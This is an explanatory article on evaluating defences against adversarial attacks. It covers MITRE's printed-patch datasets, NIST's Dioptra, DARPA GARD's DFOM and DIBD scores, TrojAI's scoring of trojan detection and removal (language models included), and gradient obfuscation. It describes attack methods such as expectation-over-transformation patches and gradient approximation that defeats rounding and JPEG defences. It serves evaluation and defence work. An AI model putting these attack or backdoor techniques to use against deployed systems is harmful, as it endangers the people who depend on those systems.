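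Researchers can generate digital attacks by the thousand, but to test a physical attack someone has to print it, take it outside and photograph it. MITRE researchers did this work for the rest of the field when they made the *APRICOT* dataset (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019). In the summer of 2019, they gave printed patches to 20 volunteers, who photographed them with their phones in public places. The dataset has 1,011 photographs of 60 patches, with one patch in each photograph.

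The patches make a detector report objects that aren't there. Braunegg and colleagues chose ten target objects, including a person, a cat, a clock and a suitcase. For each target, they made a round patch and a square one against each of three detectors (Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet). Such a patch on a road could make a self-driving car brake for a person who isn't there.

To make a patch that works from many positions, the researchers used a method called expectation over transformation. They looked for the patch $\hat p$ that solves

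$$\hat{p} = \arg\min_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[L\big(f_\theta(t(x,p)),\, y'\big)\right]$$

Here *x* is an ordinary photograph, *t* pastes the patch into it at a random position, size and rotation, $f_\theta$ is the detector, and *y′* is the wrong object that the attacker wants it to detect, so the attacker minimises the loss. Averaging over many random placements prevents the patch from relying on any single one. The researchers adjusted each patch 500 times and printed it ten inches across on matt card.

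The volunteers varied the distance, the angle and the lighting, and the patch typically fills only about 2% of the picture. Braunegg and colleagues counted a patch as successful if the detector reported an object there with a confidence above 30%. They discarded any detection whose box was more than twice the patch's size, since it probably came from something behind the patch, such as a bench. As a comparison, they also pasted the patches digitally into other photographs. The table shows how often each detector fell for patches made to fool it:

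| Detector | Saw the target object: digital | Saw the target object: printed | Saw any object: digital | Saw any object: printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Printed patches did much worse than digital ones, and Braunegg and colleagues concluded that fooling detectors in uncontrolled settings is hard. But the patches also differed in size. The digital ones covered between 5% and 25% of the picture, and large patches work better. Among patches that covered less than 10%, those made for Faster R-CNN caused it to detect the target object in 7% of the digital tests and 15% of the photographs. For this detector, the fall from 50% with digital patches to 17% with printed ones may therefore be due more to size than to printing. Small printed patches did cause it to detect any object less often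 than small digital ones, in 41% of cases against 80%, but even here the digital patches were usually larger.

Another reason the figures for detecting any object are hard to interpret is that the dataset has no photographs of ordinary printed shapes for comparison. Square patches often made the detectors report kites, and in the digital tests round ones often made them report doughnuts. A detector that labels a bright printed disc a doughnut might do the same with a colourful plate, so nobody can tell from the dataset how many of these errors the attack caused. The figures for the target object are better evidence, since a patch is unlikely to look like a suitcase by chance.

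Patches made for one detector sometimes fooled another. Those made for SSD caused Faster R-CNN to detect the target object in 14% of the photographs, but caused SSD itself to do so in only 6%. The difference between the detectors mattered more here than full knowledge of the model, which usually helps an attacker. But no patch made for Faster R-CNN or RetinaNet caused SSD to detect the target object in a photograph.

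### Spotting the patches

Braunegg and colleagues also tried several ways to spot the patches. The most successful was to train a new detector to find both ordinary objects and patches, using photographs with similar patches digitally pasted in. Its average precision at finding APRICOT's patches was 0.943, where 1 is perfect, and 0.936 when it was trained on squares and circles of random noise instead. The detector had apparently learned to look for bright, busy, sharp-edged shapes, and hardly needed attack patterns in its training. This is encouraging for defenders facing gaudy patches, but the researchers warned that an attacker could probably get past the detector by using colours and textures closer to those of a natural scene.

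Their other methods needed little or no advance knowledge of the attack. One switched off random parts of the detector several times to see whether its answer changed, because they expected a real apple to produce a steadier answer than a patch. Another used a network that compresses and rebuilds small squares of a picture. The network was trained on ordinary photographs, so it rebuilt patches badly, but it also rebuilt leaves badly, which caused false alarms. Braunegg and colleagues considered such methods more realistic because new attacks keep appearing, but they did not consider any of their defences a solution.

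### The limits of fixed photographs

APRICOT's photographs show a fixed set of patches that MITRE made in 2019 to fool three models. Testing a 2026 detector on these photographs is therefore a transfer attack, and a low success rate shows only that those patches do not work well on the new detector. An attacker with access to that detector could make new patches for it. Tests of a new defence have the same limitation, because MITRE did not design the patches to overcome it.

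GARD addressed this with DAPRICOT (Dynamic APRICOT), for which photographers placed green screens where the patches would go. They photographed 15 scenes, each with three shapes of screen at three distances, three heights and three camera angles, for a total of 1,215 combinations. They also recorded the lighting, so that software can draw a patch on the screen and shade it roughly as if it had been printed. Testers can therefore make a new patch for any detector without taking more photographs.

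Newly generated patches were far more effective than APRICOT's printed ones, which had succeeded in 17% of cases against the same type of detector. In Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, a version of PGD confined to the patch made Faster R-CNN detect the target object in 99% of cases, with or without JPEG compression. A second attack, Robust DPatch, succeeded in 56% of cases without compression and 61% with it. The 99% figure is not a real-world rate, because a patch drawn by software avoids the printer and most of the camera's distortions. But a defence tested only on APRICOT would have faced a much weaker attack.

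DARPA said in 2021 that APRICOT lets users "project things in 3D", which fits DAPRICOT much better than the original photographs.

The original APRICOT dataset marks each patch with a rectangle. This is too crude for testing a defence that tries to cut the patch out of the picture, because a rectangle around a round patch also contains background. *Segment and Complete* (2021) introduced APRICOT-Mask, a set of exact patch outlines traced by three people. Testers can use these outlines to check how much of a patch such a defence removes and how much of the scene it removes by mistake.

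### Dioptra

NIST built Dioptra to deal with the large number of possible tests. *Motivation*, part of the software's documentation, describes a "combinatorial explosion" of attacks, defences, models and datasets. Even a modest study that tests four levels of JPEG compression on three models and two datasets, against five attacks, needs 120 runs. If each run takes half an hour, that is 60 hours of computing, and the tester has to keep track of which settings produced each result.

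In Dioptra, the user builds an experiment from interchangeable parts, such as a dataset, a model, an attack, a defence and a measurement, and lists them in a short text file. Each part can be the user's own code. Dioptra checks that the parts fit together, runs them, and stores the results with a snapshot of everything that went into the experiment. The user can control Dioptra from a web page or another program.

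*Motivation* contains no measured results, but Armory's RESISC-45 test shows how Dioptra could help. If a tester reran it and got 45% accuracy under the perturbation attack, where Armory's developers got 40%, the cause might be a different compression quality, a weaker attack or a different set of pictures. Anyone with complete records of both runs could compare them and find the difference. A record would also have shown a careful reader of HEART's tutorial that the PGD attack took a single step. However, keeping a record does not make a weak attack stronger, and Dioptra can store misleading results.

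Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, presented an early version of Dioptra to a government advisory board in July 2022. According to Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems* (2022), he described it as a way to compare security techniques under many different attacks, datasets and conditions. The software remained in alpha for two years. A NIST spokesperson told SC Media that this stage ended on 26 July 2024 (*NIST releases open source platform for AI safety testing*), but NIST's *Dioptra Test Platform* dates version 1.0.0 to 5 July and version 1.0.1, which changed only the catalogue information, to 24 July. NIST has since released version 1.1.0.

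Dioptra and Armory can run many of the same tests, and MITRE staff, including Keith Manville, an author of both APRICOT and Dioptra, worked on both projects. The tools differ mainly in their intended users. DARPA wanted Armory to compare new defences under GARD's scenarios, so Armory includes those scenarios. NIST intends Dioptra for a wider group that includes developers testing their own models, buyers deciding whether to accept one, and auditors. ADMIN Magazine's *NIST Releases Open Source Tool for Assessing Risk of AI Models* quotes NIST's announcement, which said that agencies and smaller businesses could use Dioptra to check developers' claims. A buyer with a specific concern about one model needs a flexible tool more than a standard ranking, but if two buyers each design their own tests, they can't compare their scores.

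Dioptra also has some practical limits for buyers. Users can log in to version 1.1.0, but NIST's *Dioptra* describes controls over what each user may see as "coming soon", so a laboratory that tests confidential models from competing companies would probably need a separate copy for each company. When NIST released the software in 2024, BTW Media's *NIST re-releases Dioptra tool to combat AI security threats* reported that it worked only with models running on the user's own computers. This would exclude most commercial chatbots, although a user could perhaps write a plugin to reach one. NIST first built Dioptra to test image classifiers, and government testers of language models and agents often use other software, such as Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute.

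### The Pentagon's own versions

CDAO, the Pentagon office that took over some of GARD's tools, runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a programme that collects software for testing AI models across the armed forces. CDAO's slides from February 2024 list ART and Armory among JATIC's tools. Other tools on the list check whether test data resembles training data, or simulate ordinary problems such as a blurred sensor. At that stage, JATIC focused on image classification and object detection, the tasks that most of GARD's evasion tests covered.

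HEART is the part of JATIC that builds directly on ART. IBM created it with the JATIC programme, according to *DATAWorks*, a web page for a talk on the software. It has fewer attacks than ART but more guidance, and it includes a version for people who write little code. It also follows a common standard for models, data and measurements, so a tester can use the same wrapped detector in JATIC's other tools.

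CDAO hoped that its guidance and tools would let testers without expertise in AI reach "an ~80-90% solution", so the quality of the examples is important. An expert who reads Amelia's code will notice that PGD takes one step and ignores the compression, but a newcomer may copy the settings, replace her detector with one from a real drone, and report that compression more than tripled its score under attack. HEART's *How To Apply JPEG Compression Defense* does warn users that a model can remain vulnerable even with a defence. Giving the example attack enough steps to use its whole budget could reduce the risk further.

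## How the programmes score a defence

A model that gets 50% of attacked inputs right might have an excellent defence or a poor one, depending on how accurate it was before the attack and how much damage the attack would have done to an undefended model. GARD's two main scores take both into account.

### GARD's two main scores

DARPA built the scores from four accuracies:

- *N* is the accuracy of the undefended model when nobody attacks it.
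- *P* is the accuracy of the undefended model under attack.
- *B* is the accuracy under attack with a baseline defence.
- *M* is the accuracy under attack with the new defence.

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers. The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares that recovery with the baseline's:

$$\mathrm{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

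A DFOM of 1 means the defence undoes all the damage, and a DFOM of 0 means it does nothing. A DIBD above 1 means the new defence beats the baseline, which DARPA called the ultimate goal.

Suppose an evaluator tests one defence twice, first with a strong attack and then with a weaker one:

| | Strong attack | Weaker attack |
|---|---|---|
| *N*, no attack | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| *P*, no defence | 0.10 | 0.60 |
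| *B*, baseline defence | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| *M*, new defence | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| DFOM | 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.50 | 0.20 / 0.30 = 0.67 |
| DIBD | 0.40 / 0.35 = 1.14 | 0.20 / 0.10 = 2.0 |

The defence is the same in both columns. It scores better in the second because the attack is worse.

DARPA knew about this kind of problem. It also listed a simpler measure, *N* − *M*, the accuracy still missing with the defence in place, and warned that a team could game it with a weak attack and a weak defence. In the example, *N* − *M* falls from 0.40 to 0.10. With an attack that does nothing, even a model with no defence would score a perfect 0.

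DFOM and DIBD are harder to game because they divide by the damage done, or by the baseline's recovery. But this fully corrects for a weak attack only if the defence recovers the same share of the damage at every attack strength. Many defences don't do this. Compression, for example, has a higher DFOM against faint changes than against strong ones.

DFOM is most misleading when an attack is strong against the undefended model and weak against the defended one. This can happen when the tester computes the attack without the defence, as Armory's developers did in their test of compression on satellite pictures. *P* is then low and *M* is high, so the DFOM can approach 1. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that a high robust accuracy can reflect either a strong defence or a weak attack. DFOM has the same ambiguity and, unlike robust accuracy, is not a reliable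 upper limit, because overestimating *M* raises it but overestimating *P* lowers it.

### Accuracy lost on clean inputs

Neither score includes the defended model's accuracy on clean inputs. *N* comes from the undefended model, and *M* comes from the defended model under attack.

Suppose two defences both reach *M* = 0.50, but one keeps 89% accuracy on clean inputs and the other only 60%. They get the same DFOM and the same DIBD. If an attacker alters one input in a thousand, the first system will be right about 89% of the time and the second about 60%, so most users would be better off with no defence than with the second.

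The scores do limit this loss indirectly. A model is rarely more accurate under attack than on clean inputs, so a defence with 60% clean accuracy is unlikely to get *M* above 0.60. If *N* = 0.90 and *P* = 0.10, its DFOM is then unlikely to exceed 0.63. A team therefore has to preserve nearly all of the clean accuracy to reach a DFOM of 0.95, but can lose much of it and still reach 0.3.

### The goals for each phase

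DARPA set numerical goals for GARD's three phases:

| Input | Phase 1: DFOM / DIBD | Phase 2: DFOM / DIBD | Phase 3: DFOM / DIBD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 2 | above 0.95 / 3 |
| Sound | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 10 | above 0.95 / 100 |
| Video | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.7 / 10 | above 0.95 / 100 |

The DIBD goals for sound and video look extraordinarily ambitious, but whether a team can meet them depends mostly on the baseline. Dividing one score by the other cancels *M* − *P*:

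$$\frac{\mathrm{DFOM}}{\mathrm{DIBD}} = \frac{B-P}{N-P}$$

The right-hand side is the baseline's DFOM. A new defence can hardly have a DFOM above 1, because the defended model would have to be more accurate under attack than the undefended model was when not under attack. So a DIBD above 100 is possible only if the baseline recovers less than 1% of the lost accuracy. If the baseline recovers 2%, even a perfect defence gets a DIBD of only 50.

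With *N* = 0.90 and *P* = 0.10, *B* would have to be below 0.108. In a test on 100 recordings, the baseline's smallest possible gain is one recording, or 0.01, which gives a perfect defence a DIBD of 80. If the baseline gains nothing, the DIBD is undefined because the formula divides by zero. No team could therefore meet the goal on a test of that size. On 1,000 recordings, a perfect defence would meet it if the baseline gained between one and seven recordings.

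The image goals can also be impossible to meet. In Armory's test on satellite pictures, compression raised accuracy under the perturbation attack from 6% to 40%, compared with 93% on clean pictures. Compression's DFOM is therefore 34/87, or 0.39, which meets the phase 1 goal for images. A new defence with compression as its baseline would need an accuracy above 108% to meet the phase 3 goal of a DIBD above 3.

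DARPA may have expected the baselines for sound and video to be almost useless. It noted that there was much less research on audio attacks than on image attacks, and that most video methods treated the frames as still pictures. It also said the goals used "the DFOM or DIBD metrics", so it is unclear whether a team had to meet both.

### How much depends on the baseline

Within a single test, every team faces the same *N*, *P* and *B*, so DFOM and DIBD both rank the defences in the same order as plain accuracy under attack. The formulas matter when comparing results from different tests. DARPA preferred DIBD for this because a consistent baseline shows how hard each scenario is to defend.

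This works only if the baseline suits every scenario about equally well. DARPA's example of a baseline was adversarial training, with a perturbation size chosen to suit the dataset, but the baselines in Armory's evasion scenarios are forms of compression. In the strong-attack example above, a worse baseline with *B* = 0.20 would raise the new defence's DIBD from 1.14 to 4.0.

Compression is a particularly poor baseline against patches. In Armory's DAPRICOT test, the stronger patch attack succeeded 99% of the time with or without compression. If accuracy is counted as the share of attacks that fail, *B* equals *P* and the DIBD is undefined. In the satellite test, compression lowered accuracy under the patch attack from 23% to 21%. A new defence that raised accuracy to 43% would have a DIBD of −10, despite being a clear improvement.

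Average DIBD can also be misleading, because a scenario with a weak baseline can dominate it. Suppose the baseline recovers 50% of the lost accuracy in one scenario and 2% in another. A defence that recovers 80% in the first and 20% in the second has DIBDs of 1.6 and 10, with an average of 5.8. A defence that recovers 40% in both has DIBDs of 0.8 and 20, with an average of 10.4. The second defence has the higher average DIBD, although it has the lower average DFOM and does worse than the baseline in the first scenario.

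### Variation between samples

Both scores vary with the inputs that the evaluator draws, so DARPA wanted teams to present them as histograms. In a test on 100 images, an accuracy of 0.50 has a standard error of about 0.05. If only *M* in the strong-attack example changed by that much, the DIBD would fall to 1.00 or rise to 1.29. A DIBD of 1.14 on 100 images is therefore weak evidence that the new defence beats the baseline.

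DARPA also required the targets to be "in the 90th percentile" of the values from random samples. Taken literally, this rule is lenient, because the 90th percentile is the value that 90% of the results fall below. A team whose DFOM exceeded 0.7 in only 30 of 100 samples would meet the phase 2 goal. DARPA seems more likely to have wanted 90% of the samples to beat the goal, in which case the same team would fall far short.

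### Secondary measures

DARPA did not intend to judge defences on these two scores alone. Evaluators were also to consider:

- what the attacker needs, such as white-box access, a number of queries or a number of poisoned examples
- errors in detecting attacks, including false alarms, missed attacks and failures to recover from targeted attacks
- the computing effort, time, access and knowledge needed to run the defence, with real-time defences kept separate from offline ones
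- the same costs for training the defence
- the number of operations in the best, average and worst case, and the hours of processor time on standard hardware
- energy consumption, where size, weight and power are limited.

Some of these could change the verdict on a defence. Suppose a defence raises the number of queries an attacker needs from 1,000 to a million, but the attacker still succeeds every time eventually. An evaluator who allows unlimited queries would give the defence a DFOM of 0, although it could be very useful for a web service that blocks users after 10,000 queries. Conversely, DARPA acknowledged that a defence might exceed its DFOM goal but need too much computing power to be practical.

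Of the measures on the list, false alarms come closest to clean accuracy, since a detector that rejects ordinary inputs makes the system less useful. They do not include clean inputs that the defence accepts but labels wrongly. DARPA set no numerical goals for the secondary measures and gave no general formula for combining them with DFOM and DIBD.

### Scoring trojan detectors

In the detection rounds of TrojAI, IARPA's programme on trojans hidden in AI models, teams submitted programs that examine a finished model and return the probability that it contains a trojan. NIST ran them on hidden models and knew which ones were trojaned. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, explain that the main score was at first cross-entropy. For a model whose true status is *t* (1 if trojaned, 0 if clean) and a detector's probability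 *p*, it is

$$-\left[t\ln p + (1-t)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

The evaluator takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer for each model, then averages this over all the models. Lower scores are better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.693, however many of the models are trojaned. A detector that gives a trojaned model only a 0.01 probability of being trojaned scores 4.6 on that model, nearly seven times as much.

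A team passed the first round of TrojAI if it scored below 0.3465, half the score for guessing (TrojAI, 2020, *TrojAI Round 1 Completion*). A team would get that score by giving the correct answer a probability of 71% every time. On models held back for a final check, the teams IceTorch and Perspecta scored 0.225 and 0.281. The 95% confidence interval listed for IceTorch's result was 0.098, larger than the gap between the two teams.

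Cross-entropy depends heavily on how confident a detector is. Suppose a detector classifies 95 models out of 100 correctly and gives the same probability to its chosen answer each time:

| Probability given to the chosen answer | Models classified correctly | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 95% | 0.46 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.24 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 0.20 |

The yes-or-no answers are the same in every row, but the first version would have failed round 1 and the others would have passed. The best probability here is 0.95, because it matches how often the detector is right. Reese and colleagues report that the early detectors were reasonably accurate but badly calibrated, meaning that their probabilities did not match their success rates. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting the probabilities and learned to clip extreme ones, which improved their scores without making the detectors any better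 at finding trojans.

NIST's leaderboard also showed the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth. It penalises confident mistakes less heavily, since the squared difference for any one answer is at most 1. Another column showed ROC-AUC, which the programme eventually made its main score.

ROC-AUC is the area under a curve that plots the share of trojaned models a detector catches against the share of clean models it wrongly flags, as the alarm threshold changes. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

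For example, suppose a detector gives three trojaned models probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and three clean models 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. The trojaned model has the higher probability in eight of the nine possible pairs of a trojaned and a clean model, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Dividing all six probabilities by ten leaves their order, and therefore the ROC-AUC, unchanged, but raises the cross-entropy from 0.44 to 1.47.

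Reese and colleagues say that the programme switched to measure how well detectors tell trojaned models from clean ones, rather than how well teams calibrate probabilities. The change makes sense for comparing research methods, but a buyer also needs calibrated probabilities. After the division by ten, the detector gives no model a probability above 0.09. A buyer who raises an alarm at 0.5 would accept all three trojaned models, and would need other models already known to be clean or trojaned to find a better threshold.

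A detector with a high ROC-AUC can also produce mostly false alarms when trojans are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, which would normally mean a ROC-AUC above 0.9. If one model in 1,000 has a trojan, a buyer who checks 1,000 models can expect about 50 false alarms and will probably catch the one trojaned model.

### Scoring attempts to remove a trojan

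TrojAI later added rounds in which teams tried to make a trojaned model safe to use. It scored these attempts by fidelity, which multiplies the share of the trojan's success that the team removed by the share of ordinary accuracy that the model kept:

$$\mathrm{Fidelity} = \frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}} - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{before}}} \times \frac{\mathrm{Accuracy}_{\text{after}}}{\mathrm{Accuracy}_{\text{before}}}$$

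ASR is the attack success rate, here the share of attempts in which the trigger works. Unlike DFOM and DIBD, fidelity directly penalises accuracy lost on clean inputs. But it also allows a gain in one factor to make up for a loss in the other. Suppose a model starts with an attack success rate of 100% and an accuracy of 90%, and two teams repair it:

| | Attack success rate | Accuracy | Fidelity |
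|---|---|---|---|
| First repair | 0% | 64.8% | 1.00 × 0.72 = 0.72 |
| Second repair | 28% | 90% | 0.72 × 1.00 = 0.72 |

The first repair stops the trigger completely, but the repaired model gets more than a third of ordinary inputs wrong. The second preserves the model's accuracy, but an attacker who can try five times has about an 81% chance of succeeding at least once if the attempts are independent. Reese and colleagues accept that users must decide for themselves how much robustness and accuracy they need.

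Reese and colleagues compare three methods on image classifiers. Weight pruning deletes some of a model's parameters to try to remove the trojan. The other two methods, developed at the research institute SRI, use a second network that compares the model's internal activity on each new input with its activity on 300 reference images. In the rejection version, this network rejects inputs that look trojaned, while in the activation-correction version it changes the internal activity so that the model gives the right answer.

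| Method | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, trojaned models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Rejection | 0.20 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Activation correction | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The report lists the fidelity of activation correction as 0.97 in its table but 0.94 in its text. The lower figure is probably right. For clean models, the programme set the first factor of fidelity to 1, so their fidelity depended only on how much accuracy they kept. If half the models were clean, and the original models had attack success rates and accuracies close to 100%, the fidelities calculated from the table's other columns are 0.52, 0.79 and 0.94.

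Weight pruning ruined many of the clean models and scored 0.52, only slightly more than a team would score by returning every model untouched. That team would score 0 on the trojaned half and 1 on the clean half, for an average of 0.50.

Activation correction did far better, but it relied on resources that a defender may not have. SRI trained the second network on 288 street-sign classifiers, half of them trojaned, with up to 20 poisoned examples from each model. In a separate experiment, using reference images from a different kind of data raised the attack success rate from 18% to 29%. Reese and colleagues question how realistic it is to rely on poisoned examples, since attackers don't usually reveal their triggers.

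For language models, the programme replaced accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, on which guessing gets about 25%. Results on the leaderboard from late 2024 include:

| Entry | Attack success rate after repair | MMLU, trojaned models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest fidelity | 66% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Second-highest fidelity | 59% | 53% | 0.51 |
| "trojai-example" | 76% | 59% | 0.45 |
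| Lowest attack success rate | 41% | 25% | 0.30 |

The best fidelity score, 0.52, must include credit for clean models, because a trigger that still works 66% of the time has lost at most 34% of its success. Judging from the MMLU averages, about 57% of the models were trojaned, so an entry that changed nothing would have scored about 0.43, only about 0.09 below the best team. The entry with the lowest attack success rate scored worse than an unchanged entry would have, because its defence reduced the models to chance performance on the exam.

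## Why a fixed set of attacks overstates a defence

A model is robust on an input only if it gives the right answer after every change that the threat model allows. Testers cannot check every change. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and under a budget of 8 each number can usually take 17 values. The photograph therefore has about $10^{3780}$ allowed versions, and an attack suite typically tries a few thousand of them.

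Every successful change that the suite misses counts in the defence's favour. Let $c(x)$ be 1 if the model classifies $x$ correctly and 0 if it does not, let Δ be the set of allowed changes, and let $A$ be the suite, in which each attack $a$ turns an input into one altered version within the budget. Then

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{\delta\in\Delta} c(x_i+\delta)\;\le\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{a\in A} c(a(x_i))$$

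The left side is the true robust accuracy, and the right side is the measured accuracy. The suite's altered inputs all belong to the allowed set, so the worst of them can't be worse than the worst in the whole set. Adding attacks to the suite can only lower the right side or leave it unchanged. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that computing the left side exactly is NP-hard even for a network with one layer, so no known method is fast in all cases.

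A fixed set of attacks can rank defences in the wrong order if it overstates some more than others. Suppose defence X measures 55% robust but is truly 50% robust, while defence Y measures 70% but is truly 20%. Y scores 15 points higher, so a buyer who trusts the ranking would choose it over X, even though it is truly 30 points less robust.

Reversals like this have happened. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran the same four attacks on defences from recent conference papers. Their tests included 25 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8, among them the network from Mądry and colleagues and later defences by Zhang and Xu, by Wang and Zhang, and by Carmon and colleagues:

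| Defence | Robust accuracy in its own paper (rank) | Robust accuracy in Croce and Hein's test (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Xu | 68.7% (1st) | 36.5% (17th) |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9% (2nd) | 26.9% (22nd) |
| Carmon and colleagues | 62.5% (3rd) | 59.5% (1st) |
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% (17th) | 44.0% (10th) |

Some of the original papers used only part of the test set, which could explain a difference of one or two points but not a 40-point difference.

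### Certified defences

A certified defence provides a proof, for a given input, that no allowed change can alter the model's answer. The share of inputs that have both a correct answer and a proof is a lower limit on robust accuracy. Accuracy under attack is an upper limit, and the two together sometimes give a narrow range for the true value. In Croce and Hein's tests, one network for reading handwritten digits had a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy under attack of 93.96%, so no future attack limited to the same allowed changes can lower the second figure by more than 0.64 percentage points.

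For larger models, the best-known method is randomised smoothing, in which the defender classifies many copies of the input with random noise added and returns the most common answer. A small shift of the original image hardly changes the cloud of noisy copies, so it can't swing the vote far. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning answer has a probability *p* above one half, the answer can't change within an $\ell_2$ distance of

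$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, a 90% majority gives a radius of 0.64 and a 99% majority gives 1.16.

This takes a lot of computing time, because estimating *p* well can require thousands of copies per input. Even then *p* is an estimate, so the guarantee holds with high confidence, not certainty. Accuracy on clean inputs also falls because noisy pictures are harder to classify, and it falls further with a larger σ. The guarantee is for $\ell_2$ changes, and an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8 lets an attacker move a CIFAR-10 picture by up to 1.74 in $\ell_2$ distance, well outside both radii above. In 2020 Croce and Hein judged that certified defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 when the allowed changes were large. The certified figure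 can also be far too low, especially if the developer did not train the model for certification.

A certified defence is proven to resist only changes within a set distance of the original input. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, lists certified defences among those that researchers have attacked successfully, and cites the "Shadow Attack" by Ghiasi and colleagues. That attack makes large but inconspicuous changes that lie beyond the certified distance, so the proof remains true but doesn't protect against them.

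### How a defence can hide its gradients

Most strong attacks follow the gradient of the loss, so a defence can score well by making the gradient useless. FGSM fooled the toy four-pixel classifier by changing an image's pixels from 0.6, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. If a defender rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1 before classifying, both images stay unchanged, so the altered one still fools the classifier.

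But FGSM no longer finds it. Raising a pixel from 0.60 to 0.61 makes no difference after rounding, so the loss does not change, the gradient is zero, and FGSM leaves the image unchanged. The tester then records a perfect score, even though the defence gives no protection.

An attacker who knows about the rounding can easily bypass it by including the rounding step when computing the model's answer and ignoring it when computing the gradient. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) generalised this method in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They replace the troublesome step with a smooth function that behaves roughly like it, but only when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack may need more iterations, but it usually points in a useful direction.

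Rounding produces one kind of broken gradient, and Athalye and colleagues describe two others. Some defences make random changes to the input or the network each time they run, so a gradient computed on one run is of little use on the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs, a method called expectation over transformation, which MITRE used to make printed patches work from many positions. Other defences clean up the image in a long loop of calculations, and a gradient passed back through the loop shrinks to almost nothing or grows out of control. The attacker can avoid passing a gradient through the loop by searching only among images that the clean-up would leave unchanged.

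Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted for 2018. All nine claimed to withstand white-box attacks, and none came with a proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients. The researchers defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, within the threat model that each paper had set for itself. Some of the falls were very large:

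| Defence | Claimed robust accuracy | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Transforming the input (strongest of five methods) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 33% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves an image towards more typical ones | 46% | 9% |

The rows in the table use different datasets and budgets, so they can't be ranked against each other. Thermometer encoding turns each pixel into a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combining it with adversarial training gave lower accuracy under attack than adversarial training alone, which kept about 50% in the same test. The developers had trained the network against an attack that the encoding had already weakened, so the network never learned to resist a strong one. Adversarial training by itself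 was one of the two defences that did not hide gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower its claimed accuracy.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) describes an attack that gets past JPEG compression, one of the five input transformations it examined, by ignoring the compression when calculating gradients. The paper appeared a year before DARPA announced GARD, yet compression became the usual baseline in Armory's evasion tests. Armory's developers found that compression raised accuracy on the attacked satellite pictures from 6% to 40%, but accuracy would probably be well below 40% if a tester used the 2018 method.

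An overstated baseline unfairly lowers the new defence's DIBD. If the new defence reaches 50%, its DIBD is 44/34, or 1.3, but it should be 44/4, or 11, if compression really reaches only 10%.

Testers can look for signs that a defence is hiding its gradients. A one-step attack may beat a many-step one, a black-box attack may beat a white-box one, or random guessing may find successful changes that the gradient attack missed. Other signs are that allowing larger changes to the input does not help the attacker, or that some inputs are still classified correctly when the changes are unlimited. In the paper that introduced thermometer encoding, a black-box attack lowered accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack lowered it only to 80%.

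Many researchers then treated the absence of these five signs as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue that some defences based on random noise hide their gradients without showing the signs. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the list might not cover every case. Automatic checks can also miss hidden gradients. The one in *Auto-ART* (2026) caught 11 of 12 configurations known to hide gradients, and with so few cases the true detection rate could be as low as 64%.

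### Attacks designed for one defence

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) estimate that the share of defence papers that ran adaptive attacks on their own defences rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They chose 13 recent defences from three leading conferences and defeated all of them.

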